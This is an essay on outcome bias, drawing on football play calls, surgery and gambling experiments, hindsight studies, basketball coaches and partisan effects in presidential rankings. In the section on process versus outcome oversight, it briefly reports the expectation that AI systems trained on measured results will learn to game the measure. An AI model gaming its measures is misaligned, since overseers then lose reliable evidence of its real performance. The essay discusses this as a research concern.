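# Outcome bias in judging decisions, from leader rankings to AI evaluation

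## What it means to judge a decision apart from its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher or lower because of its result, even when the rater learns nothing new from the result about how good the choice was. It arises wherever people look back on choices made under uncertainty, including in malpractice suits, elections, historians' rankings of presidents and, more recently, tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Because luck affects how choices turn out, a judge who rates them only by their results will sometimes penalize sensible choices and reward foolish ones. But results are often the only evidence a judge has, and in those cases it would be a mistake to ignore them.

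### A pass from the one-yard line

Super Bowl XLIX, the championship game of American professional football, ended on 1 February 2015 with a much-disputed decision. The Seattle Seahawks trailed the New England Patriots 28–24 with 26 seconds left. They were one yard from the goal line and had up to three attempts to score, which would very probably have won them the game. Nearly everyone expected Marshawn Lynch, one of the best short-distance runners in the league, to carry the ball. Pete Carroll, the head coach, and his offensive coordinator chose a short pass instead. Malcolm Butler, a New England rookie, intercepted it, and Seattle lost. WGBH (2015), the Boston broadcaster, gathered press verdicts the next day, including "the worst play call in Super Bowl history" and an ESPN columnist's complaint that Carroll had needed only a little common sense.

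The argument for passing depends on the clock, which keeps running after a stopped run but stops after an incomplete pass. Seattle had only one timeout. An incomplete pass would have left it with that timeout and free to run or pass on the next two attempts, as the computing magazine Communications of the ACM showed with a decision tree. In the model in *Should the Seahawks Have Run?* (Anderson, 2026), a run scores 60% of the time and a pass only 45%, but Seattle has a 69% chance of winning after a stopped run and an 81% chance after an incomplete pass. Working back from the last attempt, the model gives Seattle an 84.30% chance of winning if it passes first and 84.15% if it runs first.

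Anderson puts the tipping point at an interception rate of 7 to 8%, but in the model's output, running becomes the better choice just above the 5% rate Anderson assumed. CITP's *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling*, a post on a Princeton technology-policy blog, starts from much more optimistic guesses and reaches 97.90% for passing first against 97.75% for two runs. A gap of 0.15 percentage points based on assumed inputs cannot settle which call was better. The post concludes that the call was reasonable, though a run followed by a pass would have been better.

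Passes and runs from the one-yard line also had similar results in actual games. Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up* counted 108 passes from there that season before the game, with no interceptions, and 223 runs, with two fumbles lost to the other side. Over five years, runs did slightly better, scoring 54.1% of the time against 50.1% for passes and losing the ball 1.5% of the time against 1.9%. Grantland's columnist still thought the pass was a bad decision, because New England had the league's worst defence against power running and Seattle had its second-best power-running attack. This is a fair kind of criticism, since Carroll could have known all of it before the play, but it makes the pass debatable rather than the worst call in the history of the game.

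Other decisions that evening were also judged by their results. With six seconds left in the first half, Carroll had also chosen a risky pass over the safe kick that the television announcers favoured. The pass worked, and Carroll got credit for a "gutsy" call, as The Conversation (2015) recalled. Near the end of the game, the New England coach, Bill Belichick, let the clock run down when a timeout would have saved his team time to respond if Seattle scored. Grantland found this baffling, and remarked that everyone would have been writing about Belichick's lapse if Seattle had scored.

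### Luck, hindsight and reputation

Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. An *ex ante* judgment takes the viewpoint before the result, and an *ex post* judgment takes the viewpoint after it. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) made outcome bias a research topic through experiments with stories of surgery and gambles. It quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards on the principle that a decision is a bet, and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. American tort law contains a version of this idea. According to *Regarded as Competent*, an article on the latest Restatement of that law, the standard for medical care refers to the state of knowledge at the time of treatment, which protects doctors against hindsight.

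Hindsight bias, which differs from outcome bias, is the tendency to overestimate how likely or foreseeable a result was after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 experiment, which Sanchirico describes in *Finding Error* (2003). Fischhoff gave five groups the background to a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four endings had been. One group was not told the ending. Each of the other four was told that a different one had occurred and was asked to answer as if it did not know. People tended to give the ending they had heard a higher probability than the other groups gave it.

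A bad result can therefore lower a rating in two ways. It can raise the judge's estimate of how likely that result was, which makes the choice look reckless. It can also lower the rating directly, even when the judge has been told the correct probability. Baron and Hershey used the term "outcome bias" only for the direct effect, and they stated the probabilities in their stories to rule out the other.

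The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of a person or system affects the scores for its separate qualities. That impression need not come from results.

All of these errors could affect judgments of the Seattle game. A commentator who accepts that interceptions from the one-yard line are rare, but still rates Carroll lower because this one happened, is letting luck affect the rating. One who now thinks anybody could have seen the interception coming is misjudging the odds. A third, who reveres Belichick, might call his refusal to stop the clock cunning but call the same inaction by an unknown coach a blunder. Printing the historical interception rate next to the question would correct only the error about the odds. Hiding the final score would address luck and hindsight, but removing the influence of Belichick's reputation would also require hiding the names.

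Process-based oversight means supervising or rewarding the steps, reasons or plans by which someone reaches a result, and outcome-based oversight means supervising or rewarding only the final result. Ought, a research organisation that works on AI for reasoning, illustrates the difference with an automated business adviser. Its designers could train it on business returns, so that it learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate actions that a well-equipped human supervisor approves before the results are known. Developers face a similar choice when they teach a model mathematics and can reward each step or only the answer. Sometimes people can base their trust only on process. With no record of earlier launches to go on, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

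### When a result is legitimate evidence

Whether a judge may use the result depends on what else the judge knows. Baron and Hershey sort information into what only the decision-maker had (actor information), what only the judge has (judge information, which usually includes the result) and what both have (joint information). If the decision-maker had private information, the result can hint at what it was. A patient's death after an operation, for example, might mean that the surgeon had seen warning signs and ignored them. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) generalize this, saying that the result can be "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" whenever the decision-maker has, or ought to have had, more information than the judge.

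Courts meet this condition all the time. The law-review essay *Hindsight Evidence* opens with *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 American case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The driver was unarmed. A majority of the appeals court held that the jury should not learn this, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenters replied that the absence of a gun was relevant to how the driver had moved and to whether the jury should believe the officer's description of the movement. On relevance, the dissenters have the better argument. Witnesses disputed the movement, so the jury could not be sure what the officer had seen, and a man with no gun is less likely to have moved as if drawing one. The essay treats the danger that jurors would give the fact too much weight as a separate reason a judge might exclude it.

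Sanchirico makes a similar objection to some of the experiments on hindsight. In one, by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people acting as city planners had to decide whether to pay for a winter operator on a drawbridge. The instructions steered them to say yes if they put the risk of a flood above 10%, and fewer than a quarter said yes. Other people, acting as jurors, heard that the city had hired nobody and that a flood had followed. Under instructions built around the same threshold, well over half of them held the city responsible. Sanchirico argues that a juror could reasonably suppose the city, which had built and run the bridge, knew more about debris and blockages than the case summary contained. If so, part of the difference between the two groups is sound inference, but the experiment cannot show how much.

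When people have better records of how a decision was made, they rely less on its result to judge it. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* (Durand, Moulton and colleagues, 2015) reviews a mock-jury study about a man who was not screened for prostate cancer and was later found to have it. When the doctor's notes contained no discussion of the test's pros and cons, 83% of the mock jurors thought the care fell below the proper standard. When the notes recorded such a discussion and the patient's refusal, 28% thought so, although the cancer was the same. The percentages are rough because the study had only 47 participants, and Durand and colleagues rate its quality as low, but the gap is wide.

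### How much one result is worth

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, a reply to Hershey and Baron, accused them of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. That is the fallacy of arguing that bad decisions cause bad results, this result was bad, and so the decision was bad. The charge would be fair against anyone who treated a failure as proof. It has no force against someone who merely shifts the odds, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

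odds of a good decision after the result = odds before × (chance of that result if the decision was good ÷ chance of it if the decision was bad)

Suppose good decisions succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 60%, and a judge initially thinks a decision is equally likely to be good or bad. A success multiplies the odds that the decision was good by 80/60, or 1.33, which raises the probability from 50% to 57%. A failure multiplies the odds by 20/40, or 0.5, which lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. Failure changes the judge's estimate more because it is twice as common after bad decisions as after good ones, while success is common after both.

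If the same person decides ten independent cases, either all well or all badly, each result multiplies the odds again. Eight successes and two failures give 1.33⁸ × 0.5², or about 2.5 to 1.

| Results | Probability that the decisions were good |
|---|---|
| 1 success | 57% |
| 1 failure | 33% |
| 6 successes in 10 | 26% |
| 7 successes in 10 | 48% |
| 8 successes in 10 | 71% |
| 10 successes in 10 | 95% |

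Even eight good results out of ten leave more than a one-in-four chance that the person decides badly. At these rates, a good decision-maker typically needs about thirty independent cases before a judge can be 95% sure that they decide well. The football game was only one case, and a much less informative one. In Anderson's model, Seattle loses 15.70% of the time after passing first and 15.85% after running first, so the defeat is almost no evidence about which call was better.

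### A judge who already sees everything

The arithmetic above assumes a judge who does not know whether the decision was good. A judge with the complete file knows the options, the odds, the stakes and everything the decision-maker knew or could have found out, and those facts determine the quality of the decision. If they show that it was good, the judge's probability that it was good is already 100%, and under Bayes' rule a failure cannot change that. Baron and Hershey compare this with drawing cards. Someone who knows nothing about a deck learns something about its share of red cards from each draw, but someone who knows that it is an ordinary deck, and who puts each card back, learns nothing. So a judge with the complete file should not change their assessment after learning the result, and any change is outcome bias.

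The philosopher Brian Hedden disputes how often anyone is in that position. Written summaries rarely include everything a railway employee or a therapist noticed on the job. A judge may also have all the evidence and still be unsure what it supports. Hedden's *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* gives a statistical example, in which a judge has the full data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember which of two formulas is correct. One formula puts an exposed person's chance of the disease at 99.9%, and the other puts it at 0.1%. If an exposed person then falls ill, the judge should become almost certain that the first formula is right, and so that the data pointed to danger all along. Hedden's argument holds for evidence that is hard to interpret. It does much less to justify someone who has read that an operation kills 8% of patients and thinks worse of the surgeon because this patient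 died. Hedden also accepts that people can shift their views further than the evidence warrants.

### Three questions for any case

Whether a judgement of a decision deserves trust depends largely on the answers to three questions.

1. What could the judge see? The less of the decision-maker's information and reasoning is on view, the more weight the result deserves.
2. How many independent results were there? Ten successful investments that all depended on one rising market are closer to one success than to ten. In the example above, that is the difference between 57% and 95%.
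3. Could the judged party adapt to the test? If poor decision-makers learn that the judge counts successes, they can take only easy cases. Once their success rate reaches 80%, the same as that of good ones, the count carries no information. Ought expects that AI systems trained on measured results will eventually find ways to game the measure. Explanations are open to manipulation as well: Baron and Hershey thought results especially useful where decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

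## The surgeon experiment: the same decision rated after success and after failure

To measure outcome bias, an experimenter has to tell people everything the decision-maker knew and change only the result. Baron and Hershey did this in five studies with students. In their best-known story, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

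### Five studies of surgery and gambling

In the first study, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"). They were told to evaluate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. The physician's choice of a bypass scored 0.85 on average after a success and −0.05 after a death. When the patient made the choice himself, the scores were 1.00 and 0.75. Across all matched pairs of stories, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure.

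Students gave the decision the same score in both versions of a story in 46.4% of pairs, a higher score after success in 44.3%, and a higher score after failure in 9.3%. Each student read both versions (a within-subjects design), and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. People who hear only one ending, as jurors and voters do, would probably show a larger effect.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the result, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

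The second study tested whether outcome bias arises because a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Its 41 students rated each decision on a scale from 30 to −30 and also rated how important each argument was. When a physician had decided on surgery, the importance ratings shifted with the result as predicted. They did not shift for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, although outcome bias appeared in all three sets of stories. Attention can therefore explain only part of the bias.

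Readers of a medical story may not know everything relevant to the decision, so the third study used money. A man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel settles the gamble. Students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the sure $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

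Some readers might also have treated a death as a sign of poor surgical skill. In the fourth study, the physician who made the decision did not perform the operation or have any say in who did. The 29 students also rated the physician's competence from 0 to 100. Baron and Hershey used ratings only from students who had said that the result should not affect their ratings. Success still raised ratings of the decision by 2.90 points and ratings of the physician's competence by 3.41 points. These effects are small, and 62.0% of the competence pairs were ties. One student who thought results should count seemed to treat luck as a lasting trait, writing that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

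The fifth study included cases in which a bad decision led to a win and a good one to a loss. In a between-subjects design, each of 111 students read one version of a story about a fellow student who picks a deck of cards for both of them. A red card wins each of them $20. One deck is half red, and nobody knows the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". In some versions the fellow student draws from the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching is a mistake after a red card, which suggests that the mystery deck is more than half red, and correct after a black one. But when the fellow student switched after a red card and won again, 13 students became more willing to let this person choose for them again and one became less willing. When the fellow student switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

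### A replication with 692 people

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass experiment with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their main hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Each participant read only one version of the story and had to state the 8% death rate correctly before rating the decision.

| Who chose the operation | 1988, success | 1988, failure | 2023, success | 2023, failure |
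|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gap, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original experiment. The change of design makes these figures hard to compare, so they do not show that people have become more biased. Even after a failure, the average rating was on the favourable side of zero. Nobody rated the decision without learning a result, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

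The replication weakens the original conclusion in one respect. Baron and Hershey's students mostly agreed that results should not count, so they seemed to be breaking their own rule. Most of the 2023 participants thought that results should count, with averages between 4.13 and 4.49 on a five-point scale, though they answered after rating the decision and may have been justifying what they had just done. The only 44 people who said that the result should not count also rated the decision higher after success (1.71 against 0.96), but the size of that gap is uncertain because the group is so small.

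Aiyer and colleagues had also expected people to hold the decision-maker more responsible for a failure, but responsibility ratings averaged 6.01 out of 7 after success and 5.51 after failure. In an exploratory analysis, these ratings did not appear to explain the bias. After a success, participants were also more likely to think that most people would have chosen the operation, and this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the bias.

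### How much of the effect is hindsight?

Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities and asked people to rate a decision, whereas Fischhoff asked people for probabilities and not for a rating of any decision. In the first experiment of Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, people who read about the Gurkha war without an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory was likewise 21.3% without an ending and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 such comparisons, people who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than people who had read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told readers to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated how much they would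 have foreseen.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work, with 890 participants, and two failures. The wording of the question may matter. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged with hindsight gave the actual result a 58.85% chance on average. When the researchers then asked them to judge as if they didn't know the result, the average fell to 49.22%.

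*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) measured judgments of probability and blame together in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Readers of the flood version thought a flood had been more likely than the other readers did, and they judged the farmer more negligent and more deserving of blame and punishment.

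A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgement. Almost all of the result's effect on blame passed through judgements of whether the farmer had had good reason to expect no flood and whether she had been negligent. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, had reached a similar conclusion about moral judgements. But about two-thirds of the effect on punishment came directly from the result.

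Kneer and Skoczeń then tried three ways of reducing the effect. In another version, each reader judged a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side. The table gives the remaining gap between the good and bad endings, as Cohen's *d*.

| Version of the flood story | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One ending, no correction | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Readers estimate the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
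| Readers see both possible endings, then learn which occurred | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert witness puts the risk of a flood at 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Readers judge both farmers side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |

When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled these results with those from a second story, about a speeding driver, the expert's figure and the alternative ending reliably reduced the effect on blame, but the early estimate did not. With the expert's figure, ratings of probability and negligence no longer differed significantly between outcomes, but about half of the effect on blame remained. This suggests that the mediation analysis overstated the role of hindsight, and it fits Baron and Hershey's finding that results affect ratings even when the odds are stated. The test was imperfect because more than half of the readers still put the risk above the expert's 5%.

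The side-by-side version also tests a claim about moral luck, a problem that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made famous. Suppose two people drive with equal care, and a child runs in front of one of the cars and dies. Most people accept that nobody is to blame for what they cannot control, but philosophers have assumed that we still blame the unlucky driver more, even when we compare the two directly. More than 60% of participants blamed the two farmers equally, and 86% blamed the two drivers in the speeding story equally, though only about half gave equal punishments. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that there is little puzzle about blame. However, about a quarter of their participants did have the intuition that the unlucky person is more to blame, and how common that intuition is doesn't show whether it is correct.

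### Could the effect be rational?

Hedden defends hindsight bias using a symmetry in probability theory, that P(A | B) is greater than P(A) exactly when P(B | A) is greater than P(B). If learning that the evidence strongly pointed to a flood should make someone more confident of a flood, then learning of the flood should make them more confident that the evidence strongly pointed to it. Hedden warns that trying to correct for hindsight bias could therefore make judgements less accurate. The reply *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* argues that psychologists often recognise these points and already use them in their explanations.

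The objection is a serious problem for Fischhoff's first experiment. His readers knew little about the war, and he acknowledged that people could legitimately learn something from an ending. Three of the four endings were false, but the readers couldn't have known that.

The objection also applies to the basic flood story, which gives no probability. Kneer and Skoczeń reply that the effect shrinks when people see both farmers, and they take this as evidence that the effect is an error even by people's own standards. But a rational reader could behave in the same way. Suppose a reader starts out treating every risk from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should be 67% after one flood and 33% after one dry year. A reader who sees both farms, and assumes they faced the same risk, has seen one flood and one dry year and should put both at 50%, so the difference disappears.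 The version that describes both possible endings is better evidence of bias, because readers can learn little about how dangerous the river was from an ending that did not happen.

The objection does not apply to Baron and Hershey's gambles. The wheel is fair, the odds are on the page and the gambler knows nothing that the reader does not, so a loss cannot reveal hidden evidence or a misreading of the evidence. The card study is also hard to explain as sound inference, since a careful reader would have preferred the student who lost. The surgery stories nearly rule out the objection, but a reader might doubt that the 8% figure applied to this particular patient. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that some people may not have believed what they read, but argue that the judgement is still biased if those people had no good reason to doubt it.

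### Basketball coaches after narrow games

None of the five studies tested how people judge their own decisions. The economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price tested this with professional basketball coaches in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015). According to *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article based on research Price co-wrote, they had data from more than 20,000 National Basketball Association (NBA) games.

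The test uses close games, which could easily have gone the other way. A team that loses by one point is about as good as a team that wins by one, so a coach who is learning from the score should respond to the two games in almost the same way. But coaches changed their strategy more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins, and more often after losses that everyone had expected. They also reacted to their opponents' free throws, which gave them no reason to change the line-up because the defending team cannot block them. Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014) reported that when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach became slightly more likely, by half a percentage point, to change the starting line-up for the next game.

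In the economists' model, hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team per season, according to *moral victories might spare you losing again* from BYU News, their university's news service. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump between narrow wins and narrow losses in the NBA, women's professional and college basketball, and the National Football League, though in some cases it had weakened over time.

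Hedden's argument does not explain this pattern, because coaches know their teams well and these results carry almost no information. But a coach who sees nothing wrong with the line-up may still change it after a loss because the owner, the press or the players expect a response. In that case, the coach's judgement would be sound, and the people judging the coach would be showing outcome bias.

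## Rankings of US presidents: how far experts agree and what party does to their scores

Scholars who rank US presidents know how each presidency turned out and who the president was, so results and reputations can both affect their scores. Scholars have produced these rankings since 1948, long enough to check how closely they agree and how much their own politics affects the scores.

### How the surveys work

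In 1948 the historian Arthur M. Schlesinger asked 55 historians to sort the presidents into five categories, from great to failure. This started what Lindgren (2000), in *Rating the Presidents of the United States, 1789-2000*, called a "strange modern genre". Schlesinger repeated the exercise with 75 historians in 1962. Robert Murray and Tim Blessing later surveyed 846 experts, and in 1996 Schlesinger's son, Arthur Schlesinger Jr., ran another round with 32 raters, two of them politicians.

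The cable network C-SPAN asks historians and other observers of the presidency to score each president on ten qualities, including crisis leadership, economic management and moral authority. The tenth, "Performance in Context", is an overall judgement, and C-SPAN averages all ten scores to produce its ranking. It held its first survey in 2000 and its fourth in 2021, when 142 people took part (C-SPAN, 2021). The list of scholars changes between editions, as Smithsonian Magazine noted, so a president can move up or down partly because different people are scoring.

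The Presidential Greatness Project asks political scientists and other scholars of the presidency to give each president a single score from 0 (failure) to 100 (great). *Official Results of the 2024 Presidential Greatness Project Expert Survey* (Rottinghaus and Vaughn, 2024) reports 154 usable responses from 525 people invited. The number of respondents must be higher, because 170 named Donald Trump as one of the most polarizing presidents, and the table of missing data implies that as many as 195 people rated a single president. In November 2026, *There seem to be some doubts about Trump's self-assessment as POTUS* (Carpenter, 2026) still described the 2024 list as the project's most recent.

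None of these surveys asks how good a president's choices were given what he knew at the time. Rottinghaus and Vaughn asked about "overall greatness". Lindgren, a law professor who ran another survey, told his panel to consider "the value of the accomplishments of his presidency", along with leadership and anything else that seemed relevant. One panel member, the legal scholar Annette Gordon-Reed, judged presidents by how much they achieved of what they had set out to do. A scholar who credits a president for a lucky success may therefore be answering the question correctly, but the score should not be read as a measure of how well the president decided.

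### Why agreement is not accuracy

The experts agree closely. Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, describes a composite of 12 sets of ratings, drawn from all the major expert surveys, with a reliability of 0.99 out of a possible 1. The measure is coefficient alpha, which in its standardized form is

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of sets and r is the average correlation between any two of them. Alpha rises with k, so a composite of many surveys is more reliable than any one of them. With 12 sets, an alpha of 0.99 implies an average correlation of about 0.89, which is still very high. Lindgren, who tried to recruit equal numbers of scholars from the left and the right, found a correlation of 0.94 between his ranking and the one from 1996.

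These figures mean that a new panel of similar experts would produce a similar list, but the list could still be wrong, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. If individual scores for a president vary by about 20 points, the average of 190 raters is uncertain by only about 1.5 points. But if all 190 have read the same false claim that a president was lazy, the average will contain the whole error, however many people vote.

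Raters depend on common sources. Lindgren thought scholars probably rated Ulysses Grant, Calvin Coolidge and Warren Harding more on "received wisdom" than on their records. The historian Robert Ferrell told him that even someone who had written a dozen books on the presidency would almost have to guess about some presidents. The panels also overlap. Lindgren's included Schlesinger Jr. and all six of the scholars who had advised on whom to invite.

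Historians ranked Dwight Eisenhower 20th, behind Herbert Hoover, in both 1962 and 1970, but three polls in 1982 placed him between ninth and twelfth (Pfiffner, 2000, *Ranking the Presidents*). He rose partly because scholars had begun to study records that earlier raters could not see. The political scientist Fred Greenstein used these records to argue that Eisenhower, who had seemed to leave the work to his staff, was closely involved in politics and policy. Raters were right to use this new evidence about how he made decisions.

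Pfiffner also attributes the rise to comparisons with later presidents. In 1954, after a vigorous debate among his advisers, Eisenhower decided not to send American forces to help the French in Vietnam. The decision looked better after Lyndon Johnson escalated the war there a decade later. Eisenhower had predicted that the fighting would absorb American troops by the division, so the later war could fairly count as some evidence of his foresight, but it could not make the decision itself any better.

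Expert opinions of presidents who died long ago also change. Grant rose from 33rd to 20th in C-SPAN's surveys between 2000 and 2021, and Andrew Jackson fell from ninth to 21st in the Presidential Greatness Project between 2015 and 2024. Woodrow Wilson dropped 17 places in C-SPAN's category for pursuing equal justice. Much of this probably reflects changes in what scholars know or value. Experts can agree closely at any one time even if their shared view changes over time.

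### Do the separate scores measure separate things?

Because of a halo effect, C-SPAN's ten category scores could largely reflect one overall impression of each president. Public Seminar's *Judging Presidents* reports that in the 2017 survey, the nine specific categories accounted for roughly 98.5% of the variation in the tenth, "Performance in Context".

A halo effect would produce that result, but so would averaging separate judgments. Suppose raters scored nine equally variable qualities independently and then averaged the nine scores to get the overall score. The nine scores would account for 100% of the variation in the overall score without any halo effect, while the overall score would account for only one-ninth of the variation in each quality. Public Seminar concludes that the categories add very little once readers know the overall score, but that conclusion requires evidence that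 the category scores rise and fall together, which the 98.5% figure does not provide.

Simonton compared his general measure of greatness with experts' ratings from two other surveys. In a survey of 571 experts, the measure had a correlation of 0.97 with ratings of accomplishments and 0.96 with ratings of strength. In a survey of 719 experts, its correlation was 0.90 with ratings of both the quality of a president's appointments and political skill. Simonton nevertheless rejects a "grand halo effect", because the 719 experts' ratings of character and integrity did not follow the general measure closely.

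This rules out a halo effect that covers every quality, because a rater influenced by it would also rate the great presidents as honest. A narrower halo effect is still possible, in which one famous success raises a president's scores for strength, skill and appointments but not for character. C-SPAN's raters also distinguished between some qualities in 2021, ranking Trump 32nd of 44 for public persuasion and 34th for economic management but last for moral authority and administrative skills.

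Hiding the president's name would be a better test. Simonton did this in his research on personality. One team copied descriptions from biographical sources and removed all identifying details, and a separate team matched the anonymous extracts to adjectives. Even this could not remove a halo effect already in the sources, whose writers knew how each presidency had turned out.

C-SPAN's ranking averages the overall score with the other nine, so it counts much of the same judgement twice, whatever causes the overlap. When Public Seminar ranked the presidents in the 2021 survey by "Performance in Context" alone, 52% of them moved by one or two places and 16% by three to five. Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter each fell four places.

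### Party and the same rater's scores

Joseph Uscinski and Arthur Simon studied the rankings of presidents from William McKinley to George W. Bush. Academics ranked Democrats ten places higher than Republicans on average, according to the abstract quoted in Washington Monthly. The academics also favoured Democrats more than a sample of C-SPAN viewers did. Uscinski and Simon saw partisan bias in this, and Blessing (2011) also argued, in *Reflections on the Findings of Uscinski and Simon*, that historians' politics affect their rankings. The political scientist John Sides wrote in Washington Monthly that partisan bias was likely, but that viewers and academics may also differ in what they know about a president's powers.

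The ten-place gap may also exist because the Democrats of that period were better presidents by standards that both parties accept. Rottinghaus and Vaughn's 2024 results help test this because they include separate rankings by Democratic and Republican raters. Democratic raters place the seven Democrats from Wilson to Bill Clinton an average of 14.7 places above the 12 Republicans from McKinley to George W. Bush, and Republican raters still place them 7.4 places above. Republican scholars have no partisan motive to prefer Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although Republicans in a mostly Democratic profession may have absorbed some of its outlook.

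Rottinghaus and Eady (2020), in *Presidential Greatness in a Polarized Era*, used a stronger design with data from the project's 2018 survey. They compared each rater's scores for presidents of the rater's own party with the same rater's scores for other presidents. According to the paper's online appendix, on which Vaughn also worked, sharing a president's party added 3.6 points to his rating across all presidents and 7.7 points for those since the Second World War, after adjustments for economic growth, war, scandal and several other factors.

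Comparing each rater's own scores across parties removes differences in generosity, since a scholar who gives everyone high marks gives them to both parties. Using raters from both parties also helps to separate loyalty from merit, because both groups should give a higher score to a president who was better by shared standards, whereas loyalty moves their scores in opposite directions. In 2024, for example, Republican raters scored Ronald Reagan 19.00 points above Barack Obama, and Democratic raters scored him 18.93 points below. This suggests a partisan difference of about 19 points for this pair and almost no agreed difference in merit.

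The 2018 analysis does not completely separate party bias from other explanations for the scores. Just the Social Facts' *More than politics* (2026) reports that 13% of that panel were Republicans and 30% were independents or others, which leaves 57% for Democrats. The statistical model adjusted for a list of factors but did not give each president his own baseline. If Democratic presidents were better in some way that the list missed, their scores from the many Democratic raters would look like loyalty. The design also cannot distinguish bias from honest disagreement. A scholar who values low taxes may admire Reagan for cutting them and may be a Republican for the same reason.

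Rottinghaus and Eady conclude that party and ideology alter the ratings, "albeit slightly". In a panel like theirs, an effect of 7.7 points would raise a post-war Democrat's average by 4.4 points (57% of 7.7) and a post-war Republican's by 1.0 (13% of 7.7). The difference of 3.4 points is small on a 100-point scale, but it can move a president several places, since only 2.5 points separate 13th place from 18th in the 2024 list.

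### Reagan and Obama in 2024

The table gives average ratings from the 2024 survey. The fifth column is the midpoint between the Republican and Democratic averages.

| President | Republicans | Democrats | Independents and others | Parties weighted equally | Published rating and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 94.31 | 94.73 | 91.48 | 94.52 | 93.87 (1st) |
| Reagan | 80.56 | 58.64 | 62.65 | 69.60 | 61.62 (16th) |
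| Obama | 61.56 | 77.57 | 68.87 | 69.57 | 73.80 (7th) |
| Clinton | 67.88 | 67.13 | 64.13 | 67.51 | 66.42 (12th) |
| Biden | 47.69 | 66.88 | 57.00 | 57.29 | 62.66 (14th) |
| G. W. Bush | 58.44 | 36.62 | 43.24 | 47.53 | 40.43 (32nd) |
| Trump | 31.38 | 6.66 | 13.96 | 19.02 | 10.92 (45th) |

Reagan and Obama are nine places apart in the published ranking, but they would be virtually tied, in ninth and tenth place, if each party's raters had equal weight. Trump would rise only from last place to just above James Buchanan, because Republican raters also put Trump near the bottom. Clinton's scores hardly depend on the rater's party.

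The equal weighting gives great influence to very few people. Rottinghaus and Vaughn do not give the number of Republican raters, but it can be worked out from the averages. Every Republican average is a multiple of 1/16 (Reagan's is 1,289/16), as expected if 16 people each gave a whole-number score. In the 2018 data, individual scores for post-war presidents still varied by about 16 points after the model's adjustments. With that much variation, an average from 16 people has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so either man could easily have a true lead of several points despite the tie.

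Leaving out the independents is also a choice. Independents rated Obama about six points higher than Reagan, while self-described moderates rated Obama less than two points higher.

### What a balanced panel can and cannot fix

Lindgren chose his panel to estimate what scholars would think if universities were as politically mixed as the country. His sponsors were the Wall Street Journal and the Federalist Society, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Six scholars drew up lists of experts in history, political science and law, and the organizers chose roughly equal numbers who leaned left and right. Seventy-eight experts replied, 59% of those invited.

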